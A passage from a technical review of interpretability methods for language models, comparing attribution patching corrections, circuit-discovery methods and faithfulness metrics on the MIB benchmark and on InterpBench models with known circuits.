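| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
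| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | – | 21.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual statements | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual statements | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – | 71.35 |

The correction usually works very well on IOI. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps cut the error from 19.78% to 3.54%. Pythia-410M is the exception. A single step more than doubles its error, as in the example with the wrong sign, and five steps bring the error only about four percentage points below that of attribution patching.

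On the factual task, errors stay between 32% and 64% across the five models tested, even with five steps, and Zhang and Wang's account of the error doesn't explain why. Integrating the gradient as one head moves along a straight path gives that head's exact patching effect, so the errors of both IG and the multi-step correction should approach zero as the steps get smaller. On Gemma-2-2B, the two agree to within 0.1 points, but both remain about 40% off. On Pythia-410M's IOI prompts, IG's error was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. An error that doesn't shrink with more steps probably doesn't come from curvature. The estimates and the exact runs may differ in some other way, which a second-order correction couldn't fix.

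### Flagging the doubtful scores

The same second-order term gives a warning about individual estimates. Zhang and Wang's reliability score divides its size by the size of the attribution patching estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot \delta|}$$

A value near 0 means the correction would change the estimate little, and a value near 1 means the correction would be as large as the estimate. A high score therefore means low reliability, despite the name.

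Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which helps detect the repeated name in IOI, best shows how the reliability score can help. The head has an exact effect of 0.765 and ranks 7th of 144. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th, low enough that a researcher might leave it out of the circuit. Its reliability score of 1.32 is a clear warning that the estimate is unreliable. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, but the estimate is still well below the exact effect.

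Across 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off. In another run on the same model, the same threshold flagged 7% of components, and correcting them lowered the median error by only about a tenth. For GPT-2 on IOI prompts, correcting just the components flagged at a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them.

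The score also misses cases where the function is flat at the starting point. In the earlier saturation example, $y = \min(2x, 1)$ at $x = 1$, the gradient and second derivative are both zero, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. Zhang and Wang flag estimates of exactly zero, but a nearly saturated softmax could give a tiny estimate and an even smaller correction, so the component would pass as reliable.

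### GIM's poor results on single components

GIM, one of the two best methods on the token-removal tests, did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks where Zhang and Wang compared them, all except Greater-Than on GPT-2 small. GIM also found fewer of the important heads. On factual statements with Llama-3.1-8B, its top five heads included an average of 24% of the true top five, compared with 46% for attribution patching.

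The main reason is probably that GIM estimates the effect of changing several components together. Edin and colleagues compare redundant components to two soldiers who both shoot a prisoner. Stopping only one soldier would not save the prisoner. GIM is meant to give both redundant components credit, but this credit counts as error in a test against single-component patching.

GIM was typically closer to the single effects than AtP\* or attribution patching across the heads Zhang and Wang sampled in Pythia-410M. The median error was 2.6% for GIM, 2.9% for AtP\*, 4.4% for attribution patching and 1.0% for the one-step HVP. GIM may therefore improve the estimate for a typical head while distorting the few largest.

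Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. In a separate table of ranking measures, GIM's results match attribution patching's to three decimal places on two tasks, IOI with Pythia-410M and factual statements with Gemma-2-2B. Yet GIM's overlap with the true top five is 9 and 18 points lower on those tasks. The 12 losses out of 13 come from a different table, and most are too large to depend on this discrepancy.

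### Correcting the rest with a few exact measurements

An October 2026 follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, drops the second derivatives and estimates the errors from a small number of exact patches. Zhang, Zheng and Wang noticed that on a single prompt, attribution patching's errors tend to be in the same direction. Their method, Guided-AP, exactly patches 256 neurons in a layer, 64 spread evenly across the range of estimated effects and 192 with the largest estimates. It adds the median error of the 64 to the estimate for every neuron it hasn't patched.

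Suppose five neurons have errors of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 40, a total of 47. Measuring the last one exactly reduces the total to 7. Then shifting the other four by the median of all five errors, which is 2, reduces it to 3. Shifting them by the mean instead would make all four errors worse, because the 40 pulls the mean up to 9.4.

On Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower than that of the obvious alternative of spending the same running time on exact checks of the largest estimates and leaving the rest unchanged. The reduction was 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B. The sampling has to be even, because taking the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead nearly doubled the total error on two of Gemma's three tasks.

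They also tried the second-order correction on the 256 largest estimates. On IOI, attribution patching's summed error was 1.47% of the summed effects. Five-step HVP reduced this to 1.31%, exact checks to 1.29% and Guided-AP to 0.95%. For those 256 estimates, HVP was almost as accurate as exact measurement, but it took longer than patching the whole layer exactly. Most of the remaining error came from the thousands of neurons to which neither HVP nor exact checks were applied.

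Adding the same number to all the unmeasured scores can't change their order, and both Guided-AP and the simple alternative already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction therefore helps little in finding the main causes of an output, but it is more useful to someone who needs accurate values for the whole layer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether errors measured on some prompts could be used to correct estimates on others. They measured the effects of some attention heads exactly on 50 prompts, averaged each head's error, and used that average to correct the head's estimated average effect on 100 new prompts. This cut the error on factual statements by 75% with Qwen3-8B and 79% with Qwen2.5-7B. They could not establish a gain on subject-verb agreement, and the error on IOI rose by 52% with Qwen2.5-7B.

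They trace that failure to how they chose which heads to patch. On each of the 50 prompts they patched the heads with the largest estimates, so a head's average error came only from prompts where its estimate was among the largest, and its errors on other prompts could be quite different. Choosing heads at random would remove this bias, but most of the measurements would go to heads that hardly affect the output.

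## Testing sets of components together

Patching one component at a time shows what that component does while the rest of the model runs normally. A circuit is meant to do a task without the rest of the model, so the usual test ablates everything outside the circuit at once. The circuit track of MIB runs this test on circuits of many sizes, using fixed tasks and models, and most new methods for finding circuits are now evaluated on it.

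### How MIB scores a circuit

Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them heavily, and MCQA and ARC because researchers had studied them less. The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Excluding pairings where the model is too weak at the task leaves 12 combinations of model and task, or 11 when papers average the results for addition and subtraction.

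Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual partner, so all methods are tested with the same replacements. Researchers find circuits on a training set, tune their methods on a validation set and can check results on a public test set. Scores on the public leaderboard come from a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that are not in the public data. The sets vary greatly in size across tasks. IOI has 10,000 training prompts and 1,000 in each test set, while MCQA has 110 and 50.

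The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the counterfactual prompt's answer, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every component has its counterfactual activation. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the empty circuit has −4, because it prefers the counterfactual answer. A circuit with a logit difference of 2 then has a faithfulness of 6/8, or 0.75. A circuit with a logit difference of 12 has a faithfulness of 2. Values above 1 are common, because a circuit can leave out the parts of the model that work against the right answer.

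Earlier papers used faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted the parts that help with the task, and others wanted everything that affects it, for better or worse. Mueller and colleagues therefore define two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model's edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits favour the right answer more strongly. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when they favour it about as strongly as the full model does.

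MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of edges) and joins the points with straight lines. It can also evaluate methods that score whole heads and MLP blocks, but it counts each included head or block as all of its outgoing edges.

If a circuit matched the model perfectly at every size, CPR would be 1 and CMD would be 0. A circuit chosen by random scores has so many broken paths that its faithfulness is near 0 even with half the edges in place. Faithfulness is 1 by definition when all the edges are present. A straight line between those two points forms a triangle with an area of ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, so CPR is about 0.25 and CMD, the remaining area below 1, is about 0.75. The published averages for random scores are 0.27 for CPR and 0.72 for CMD.

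Circuits for CPR contain the edges with the highest scores, so edges with negative scores come last, whereas circuits for CMD contain the edges with the largest absolute scores. The same attribution scores therefore produce two different series of circuits.

### From EAP to GIM

The table gives averages over the 11 combinations for the methods that ran on all of them.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
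|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Information Flow Routes (IFR) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Attribution patching on whole components | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| The same with IG | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

Among the 2025 baselines, which are all the rows except GIM, EAP-IG-inputs did best on both metrics. Plain EAP did almost as well on CMD but much worse on CPR. IFR, which doesn't use the counterfactual prompt or the task's answer, did worse on CMD than random scores did in three of the 11 combinations.

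Scoring whole components did poorly on average, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to the number of edges included with each component. One exception is MCQA with Llama, where the IG version for whole components has a CPR of 1.87, ahead of EAP-IG-inputs at 1.05 and even GIM at 1.65.

Some methods take too much time or memory to run on the larger models, so they have results only for the smaller ones. Each cell below gives CPR, then CMD.

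| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85, 0.03 | 1.63, 0.02 | 1.16, 0.08 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30, 0.02 | 1.21, 0.49 | 0.85, 0.36 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.98, 0.03 | 1.17, 0.20 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43, 0.03 | 1.88, 0.02 | 1.19, 0.04 |
| Filtered EAP-IG | 1.89, 0.02 | 1.71, 0.01 | 1.04, 0.08 |
| GIM | 2.24, 0.02 | 2.02, 0.02 | 2.47, 0.10 |

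Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) is a mask-learning method that gives every edge a number between 0 and 1. This number sets how much of the original signal passes through the edge, and the counterfactual signal makes up the rest. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together. One part of the training objective keeps the output close to the full model's, and another pushes the numbers towards 0, so that only the edges needed to match that output keep high values.

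*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop competition that the hybrid ensemble and filtered EAP-IG come from. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Mondorf's team built the hybrid ensemble by averaging the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a mask-learning method that started from EAP-IG's scores. The ensemble had the best CPR in the competition on the three combinations it covered.

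Nikankin's team kept EAP-IG but changed how its scores are turned into a circuit. They removed edges whose scores were unstable, controlled the mix of positive and negative edges, and chose the final set by solving an optimisation problem instead of adding edges greedily. They achieved a higher CPR than EAP-IG-inputs on seven of the nine combinations of task and model they covered. Arad and colleagues call the team's CMD scores especially strong. That is fair for most combinations, but on MCQA with Llama the team's CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs.

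Brunello's team scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. This worked well for IOI on GPT-2 small, with a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02. On Qwen-2.5 the scores were 0.35 and 0.57, not much better than random.

GIM has a higher CPR than EAP-IG-inputs on all 11 combinations. On CMD, it is better on three, worse on four and level on four. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones, which CMD doesn't measure because it drops the signs. They tested each of GIM's three changes separately only on input tokens, so it isn't clear which of them produces the higher CPR on circuits.

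Small differences in these tables are not good evidence that one method is better than another, because the MCQA test sets have only 50 prompts and some comparisons mix test sets. Arad and colleagues report scores on the private set, and Edin and colleagues say they used the public one, but the two papers' CPR figures for EAP and EAP-IG are identical to two decimal places on all 11 combinations. At least one paper must therefore be comparing new methods with baselines from the other test set.

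### RelP and the other decomposition methods

These comparisons did not include RelP or AttnLRP. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tests both on MIB, using them to score whole attention heads and MLP blocks. (Arora also led the earlier work that froze the attention weights in RelP.) The table gives CPR on the validation set. The last two columns are averages over the six Llama tasks, counting addition and subtraction separately, and over all 12 combinations.

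| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama-3.1 | Llama average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| RelP, attention weights frozen | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| RelP, ordinary attention gradient | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| IG, 5 steps | 1.29 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| IG, 10 steps | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| AttnLRP | 1.40 | 1.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
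| GIM | 1.42 | 1.80 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Exact patching, one at a time | 1.55 | 0.42 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 1.83 | 2.22 | 2.21 | 2.06 |

RelP with frozen attention averages twice as high as attribution patching on Llama, but much lower than AttnLRP. On GPT-2 small it does no better than random for IOI, while the version that lets the gradient through the attention softmax scores 1.41. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that some heads in GPT-2 small work by turning other heads' attention away from "John". But on Llama the order reverses, with frozen attention scoring 1.11 and the other version 0.41, so neither version is reliably better.

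The number of IG steps matters more for whole components than for edges. For edges, Hanna and colleagues saw little change in their circuits with more than two steps, and Arora and colleagues found that going from five steps to ten raises CPR only from 1.56 to 1.61. For whole components, the same increase in steps raises CPR from 0.82 to 1.30, and for IOI on Qwen-2.5 from 0.25 to 1.37. MIB's baselines used five steps, which may partly explain why whole-component methods did poorly in the first table.

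GIM does not outperform AttnLRP in this test. The two methods share most of their rules, and neither paper tested AttnLRP on edges, so GIM's advantage over EAP-IG on edges may come more from those shared rules than from its higher softmax temperature.

Weak and strong methods disagree mostly about MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues compared each method's ranking with that of Matryoshka Attribution and found that even the poorly performing gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly. This matches the checks on single components, in which RelP improved on attribution patching mainly for MLP outputs.

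### Learning the ranking directly

Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) has the highest CPR on MIB's leaderboard, averaging 5.6 on the private test set compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead over the runner-up ranges from 46% to 343% depending on the combination. GIM averages 2.13 on the public test set, close to the runner-up's score, so including it would not narrow MAttr's lead much.

MAttr is a mask-learning method, but it learns one ranking for circuits of every size. UGS and similar methods use a penalty to set how many edges stay open, and the researcher has to tune the penalty and train again for each size. MAttr has no penalty. It gives every component or edge a score, starts all the scores at zero and repeats these steps:

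1. Choose a circuit size $k$ at random, between 1 and one less than the total number of components.
2. Choose a training prompt and its counterfactual partner.
3. Turn the scores $s_i$ into mask values $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped sigmoid function and the constant $c_k$ makes the mask values add up to $k$.
4. Run the model with each component's output replaced by a blend: $\alpha_i$ of what it would normally compute and $1 - \alpha_i$ of its counterfactual value.
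5. Use the gradient of the logit difference to adjust the scores, raising those of components that would help the circuit if more of their signal got through.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. At size 1, their mask values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. At size 2, they are about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask value rises with the size, so a larger circuit always contains the smaller ones.

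Forcing circuits to nest seems to do little harm in practice, though it could in principle, since the best small circuit need not be part of the best large one. Arora and colleagues trained two other mask-learning methods separately at many sizes and checked whether the smaller circuits lay inside the larger ones. On average, 97% of the components in the smaller circuit were also in the larger one for one method, and 90% for the other. Even when they combined each method's separate runs into a single result, MAttr's average CPR was 0.21 higher than either method's.

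With plain gradient descent, MAttr's expected first update to a component's score is proportional to the component's IG score minus the average for all components, with these IG scores computed by weighting the middle of the path most heavily. Later updates differ because the scores have changed the masks. Most of MAttr's gain over IG comes from learning the scores. Its CPR on whole components is 1.33 without learning, about the same as IG, and 2.06 with it.

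Only differences between scores matter in MAttr, because adding the same number to every score leaves the masks unchanged. The scores are therefore not complete, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended optimising directly for the question the user wants answered, and Arora and colleagues see their method as an example of this.

### Why exact patching can lose

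Exact patching has a lower average than IG with ten steps, AttnLRP and GIM in the table for whole components, even though it involves no approximation. On edges, it has the lowest CMD for IOI on GPT-2 small but does badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. They ran exact edge patching on fewer prompts because it is slow, and it measures each edge alone, whereas the test removes many at once.

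Adding a third input to the earlier two-input example shows how much the second reason can matter:

$$y = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1) + 0.3\,x_3$$

All three inputs are 1, their counterfactual values are 0, and the output is 1.3. Patching $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone doesn't change the output, and patching $x_3$ lowers it by 0.3, so exact patching ranks $x_3$ first. But a circuit containing only $x_3$ outputs 0.3, or 23% of the full value, while one containing only $x_1$ outputs 1, or 77%.

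IG gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, so it ranks $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$. Taking the top-ranked input gives the best circuit of size 1, but taking the top two does not give the best circuit of size 2, because $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$ and adds nothing once $x_1$ is included. The best order is $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_2$. A method can only produce this order by giving $x_1$ and $x_2$ different scores, whereas a fair division of credit would score them equally because their roles are identical.

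A method that trains on whole sets can get closer to the best order, because training accounts for what each component adds when others are already present. Two identical inputs would stay tied, because MAttr would give them equal gradients at every step, but real components differ a little, and training can widen that difference.

Exact patching did even worse in reverse, when Arora and colleagues started from the counterfactual run and restored one component at a time. The average CPR was 0.28, almost the same as for random scores. Many tasks need several components in sequence, and restoring one does nothing if the others are still missing. For example, if $y = x_1 x_2$ and both inputs start at 0, restoring only one leaves the output at 0.

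This is also why GIM can have a high CPR and still estimate the effects of single components badly, as Zhang and Wang found. GIM gives credit to redundant heads, which counts as an error when a test patches one head at a time. When a test removes everything outside the circuit, a method scores worse if it leaves out both heads of a redundant pair.

Head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small is one of the name mover heads that Wang and colleagues identified on IOI. MAttr, AttnLRP and the mask-learning methods rank it highly or keep it in the circuit, while IG and exact patching rank it among the lowest of 157 components. Self-repair probably explains part of this disagreement.

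Exact patching is still more reliable than MAttr for predicting what will happen if one component fails. The benchmark gives a different result because it tests for a small set of components that works by itself.

### What a high CPR means

UGS gets a CPR of 0.97 and 0.98 on the two IOI combinations, below plain EAP's 1.20 on GPT-2 small. Its CPR is lower because it is trained to preserve the model's behaviour, and a perfect copy of the model's preference for the right name would score 1. UGS gets a CMD of 0.03 on both combinations, so its circuits closely match that preference at most sizes.

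Scores well above 1 must therefore come from circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. The size of the mismatch has a lower limit. For any one series of circuits,

$$\int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk \;\ge\; \left|\int_0^1 \bigl(1 - f(C_k)\bigr)\,dk\right| = |1 - \text{CPR}|$$

The circuits behind MAttr's average of 5.6 are thus at least 4.6 away from the model on average, whereas random circuits are about 0.75 away. By the same reasoning, GIM's CPR circuits are at least 1.13 away. GIM's CMD of 0.07 is consistent with this because it comes from the other series of circuits, ranked by absolute score.

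A high CPR is good evidence that a method can find the parts of a model that push towards an answer and leave out those that push against it. The model's actual behaviour depends on both kinds of part, so a high CPR is poor evidence that the resulting circuit explains that behaviour. When Edin and colleagues call GIM more faithful because of its CPR, they are using "faithful" in the narrower sense of separating the two kinds of part.

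MAttr is also trained to maximise the logit difference, averaged over circuit sizes, with counterfactual activations outside the circuit. CPR measures almost exactly the same quantity on new prompts. Arora and colleagues tried other training objectives on ten tasks, scoring whole components, and found that the choice of objective had a large effect on CPR.

| Training objective | CPR | Compactness |
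|---|---|---|
| Maximise the logit difference | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Maximise the right answer's probability | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Match the full model's output distribution | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Minimise CMD | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The goal of the last two objectives is to copy the model, and they give a CPR close to 1, as they should. Much of the gap between MAttr and the other methods therefore reflects what MAttr optimises. Its success is still informative, because the private test uses prompts that were not in MAttr's training data. Some rankings also transfer to related tasks, such as from subtraction to addition, which would be unlikely if the method had only memorised its training prompts.

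### Compactness

Arora and colleagues make two criticisms of CPR, even though their own method has the highest CPR score. The first is that faithfulness has no upper limit, so a very high value at one circuit size can hide failures at others. If faithfulness is 0 at every size up to 20% of the edges and 5 at 50%, CPR is about 2.25, more than twice the score of a perfect match.

The second criticism is that large circuits dominate the area. Because of the way MIB joins its ten points, the value at 50% of the edges supplies 40% of the weight in CPR, and the value at 20% supplies another 20%. The full model, whose faithfulness is always 1, supplies 25%. The five smallest sizes, from 0.1% to 2% of edges, together supply about 3%, yet circuits that small are the ones a researcher might hope to understand. CMD uses the same sizes and weights, so this criticism applies to it too.

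The compactness score that they offer instead replaces faithfulness with accuracy. Let $A(k)$ be the share of prompts on which a circuit of size $k$ prefers the right answer to the counterfactual one. Compactness is the average of $A$ over the logarithm of circuit size:

$$\frac{1}{\log k_n - \log k_1}\sum_i (\log k_{i+1} - \log k_i)\,\frac{A(k_i) + A(k_{i+1})}{2}$$

The score can't exceed 1, and the range from 0.1% to 1% of edges counts as much towards it as the range from 10% to 100%. A random circuit that gets every prompt wrong at every size up to half the edges scores 0.05.

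On edges, compactness changes the order of the methods. These are averages over the 12 combinations on the validation set.

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Edge Pruning, a mask-learning method | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| MAttr, all sizes equally likely in training | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| MAttr, small sizes more likely in training | 6.29 | 0.92 |

The standard version of MAttr is less compact than EAP-IG-inputs, a method that needs no training. A version trained more on small circuits nearly matches EAP-IG-inputs on compactness, with little loss of CPR. Training that version with plain gradient descent instead of the Adam optimiser raises its compactness to 0.94, slightly above EAP-IG-inputs, with a CPR of 5.89.

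EAP-IG-inputs has compactness scores between 0.94 and 1.00 on every Llama task, so even its smallest circuits, with 0.1% of the edges, usually prefer the right answer. These scores are encouraging for the method but leave little room to measure improvements. Compactness also doesn't measure how strongly a circuit prefers the answer. A circuit that prefers it only slightly on every prompt gets the maximum score, though it may behave very differently from the model.

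### Should a circuit include what works against the answer?

Edin and colleagues raise a different objection to CMD, that it can penalize a method for correctly finding a component with a large negative effect. Because CMD ranks components by absolute score, that component is added to the circuit early and lowers its faithfulness. A method that missed the component would avoid this penalty.

Suppose four components have effects of −3, 2, 2 and 2 that add up, so the full model's output is 3. A method with correct scores builds circuits with outputs of −3, −1, 1 and 3, so faithfulness is −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. A method that gives the first component a score of 0 builds circuits with outputs of 2, 4, 6 and 3, so faithfulness is 0.67, 1.33, 2 and 1. The average distance from 1 is 1.00 for the correct method and 0.42 for the method with the wrong score.

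CMD can also favor a method that detects negative components. Suppose the effects are 6, −3 and 1, so the full output is 4. Correct scores give outputs of 6, 3 and 4, while a method that misses the negative component gives 6, 7 and 4. The correct method is closer to the model, with an average distance of 0.25 against 0.42. CMD penalizes detecting negative components when a large negative effect is added before the positive effects that offset it.

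Mueller and colleagues include negative components because someone may want to explain everything the model does on a task, including its mistakes. That is a reasonable aim, and it requires keeping those components. However, sorting by absolute score has a weakness, since it fixes the order in which helpful and harmful edges enter the circuit. To address this, Nikankin's team reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the top positive edges and filled the rest by absolute value. Arad and colleagues suggest that this mixture, along with removing unstable edges, helps the circuit behave more like the whole model.

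Methods whose scores have no sign can't benefit from leaving out harmful components. Kramár and colleagues designed AtP\* to avoid missing important components, and it averages absolute values. This is probably why its CPR never exceeds 0.95 on whole components in Arora and colleagues' tests.

### Scores that change with the sample

Edge scores are averages over a sample of prompts, and a different sample can give a different circuit. Nikankin's team found that some edges had positive EAP-IG scores on some data from a task and negative scores on other data from the same task. This matters a great deal for CPR because an edge may enter the circuit early if its score is positive but comes last if its score is negative.

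They dealt with this by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the training prompts, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the scores on each. An edge that scores 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 on three samples is a candidate for removal because its sign changes. An edge that scores 0.1 each time stays, although its average is lower. The check is most valuable on tasks such as MCQA, where chance affects the scores more because there are only 110 training prompts.

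MAttr's results also vary, because its training involves random choices. Arora and colleagues trained the version for whole components three times. The average CPR over all tasks varied little between runs (standard deviation 0.04). But on ARC Challenge with Llama, one run scored 2.99 while the average of the three was 2.50, so a single run on a single task can be misleading.

### Testing components with zeros

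MIB's rankings depend on its use of counterfactual activations. When Arora and colleagues repeated their tests with zeros instead, MAttr still did well, but previously strong gradient methods did much worse. AttnLRP clearly beat Expected Gradients, a version of IG that samples random points along the path, although the two had performed almost equally on whole components with counterfactual activations.

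Using zeros also changes the accuracy of an empty circuit. With counterfactual activations, that accuracy is near 0 because the output favors the counterfactual answer. It is about 50% when everything is set to zero, since the output then favors neither answer. Arora and colleagues rescale compactness to allow for this difference.

Jantsch and colleagues also used zeros when they tested LTP's scores for attention heads and neurons. Recovery sometimes rose above 100%, meaning that the model was more confident in the right answer with only the top-ranked components than with all of them. Some of the removed components had been lowering that confidence, which is also why CPR can exceed 1. High recovery therefore suggests that LTP finds helpful components, but above 100% it no longer shows that the reduced model behaves like the original.

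On IOI, a simple baseline that ranks components using attention did better than LTP. This may be because IOI depends heavily on heads that attend to the names. A new method that does well only on IOI may therefore be no better than ranking components by attention.

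## Tests in which the right answer is known

The results of removal tests depend on what replaces the removed part, and tests against exact patching use each component's individual effect as the correct answer even when components are redundant. Both problems shrink if the tester knows in advance what the model relies on. To arrange this, researchers can train a model to implement a circuit they chose, use a task where grammar determines which word decides the answer, or plant a shortcut in the training data and check that the model learned it.

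### Building a model around a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, released 86 small transformers with known circuits. All but one start from a short program, which a tool called Tracr compiles directly into transformer weights. The compiled model follows the program exactly, but most of its weights are zero, unlike those of any ordinary model. Gupta and colleagues therefore use it as a template for training a new transformer:

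1. Match each component of the compiled model to a component in the same layer of the new one. The new model also has spare heads with no role in the program.
2. Run both models on one input, but give a matched pair of components the activations they would have on a second input. Train the new model to produce the same output as the compiled one.
3. Make the same kind of swap in a spare component, and train the new model to keep its output unchanged.
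4. Train on ordinary inputs too, so that the model gives the right answers when nothing is swapped.

An earlier version of the method lacked step 3, and components outside the intended circuit often ended up affecting the output.

The usual score is the AUROC over edges, which is the probability that a random edge in the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it. Suppose the two edges in the circuit score 5 and 1, and the three edges outside it score 3, 0 and 0. The circuit edge scores higher in five of the six comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores should give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

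Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the models. ACDC did best. It works backward from the output, patching one edge at a time and leaving it patched if the output barely changes. EAP with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, but plain EAP did poorly. The models' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right result. That would be another case of saturation, which integrated gradients is designed to handle.

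In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network on 25 models with known circuits and tested it on 16 others. Its median AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.950 for a method that learns a separate mask for each model. The graph network can use information from neighbouring edges when it scores an edge. Without that information, its median fell to 0.926, so most of its success came from features of the individual edges.

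These scores look better than they are because circuits contain few of a model's edges. If 50 of 1,500 edges belong to the circuit, an AUROC of 0.95 means that an average of about 72 wrong edges rank above each correct one. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) instead counts mistakes in the final circuit. EAP-IG missed an average of 1.65 true edges per model, and missed edges made up about three-quarters of its errors.

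InterpBench also contains fewer independent tests than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues examined 84 of the program-based models and set aside 48 because their circuits duplicated those of eight others. They found one more defective, which left 35. Adding models is also difficult. Of 30 further programs they tried, 21 produced transformers that failed to reproduce the program's behaviour.

### Why exact patching can score below chance

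MIB includes one model of this kind, which Mueller and colleagues trained to implement a simplified IOI circuit. It has six layers with four heads each.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Information Flow Routes (IFR) | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching on single dimensions of components' outputs, with IG | 0.62 |
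| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching on single dimensions of components' outputs | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

The methods rank differently here than on ordinary models. IFR ties with EAP-IG-inputs, although it had a much worse CMD on the other tasks. Random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little. Arad and colleagues list no score on this model for any method in their competition.

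The strangest result is exact edge patching's AUROC of 0.28. A score this far below 0.5 means that the method systematically ranks edges outside the circuit above those inside it. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72, about the same as EAP. The method's weak results elsewhere may come from using fewer prompts and patching each edge alone, but neither easily explains a score this low. Using fewer prompts adds noise, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. When each edge is patched alone, redundancy gives some circuit edges a score of zero, which ties them with useless edges, and ties also pull the AUROC towards 0.5.

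One possible cause is the sign of the scores. If the circuit edges have effects of −2 and −1 and the others have effects of 0, ranking by signed score gives an AUROC of 0, while ranking by absolute value gives 1. But EAP estimates the same effects and doesn't have this problem, so sign could be the cause only if the two methods gave different signs.

Another possibility is that single-edge patches push the model into states that did not occur in training. Training swaps the activations of whole components, whereas patching a single edge gives the receiving component a mixture of signals from two prompts. A component outside the circuit might respond to that mixture and change the answer, and a gradient taken on the original prompt wouldn't reflect this effect. However, attribution patching on single dimensions of components' outputs also uses gradients and scored only 0.30, so this can't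 be the full explanation.

ACDC also patches edges exactly, and it did best on Gupta and colleagues' models, so exact measurement is not in itself the problem. Unlike exact edge patching, ACDC leaves unneeded edges patched as it goes. If two edges are redundant, it can remove the first and then detect that the second is needed. The 0.28 comes from one small model, and more of them would have to be tested to show whether the failure is general.

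### Subject-verb agreement

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. A faithful method should therefore give "keys" a high score when it explains why a model prefers "are" to "is". Arras and colleagues used this idea to compare ALTI-Logit, LRP with frozen attention weights, AttnLRP, and two gradient methods.

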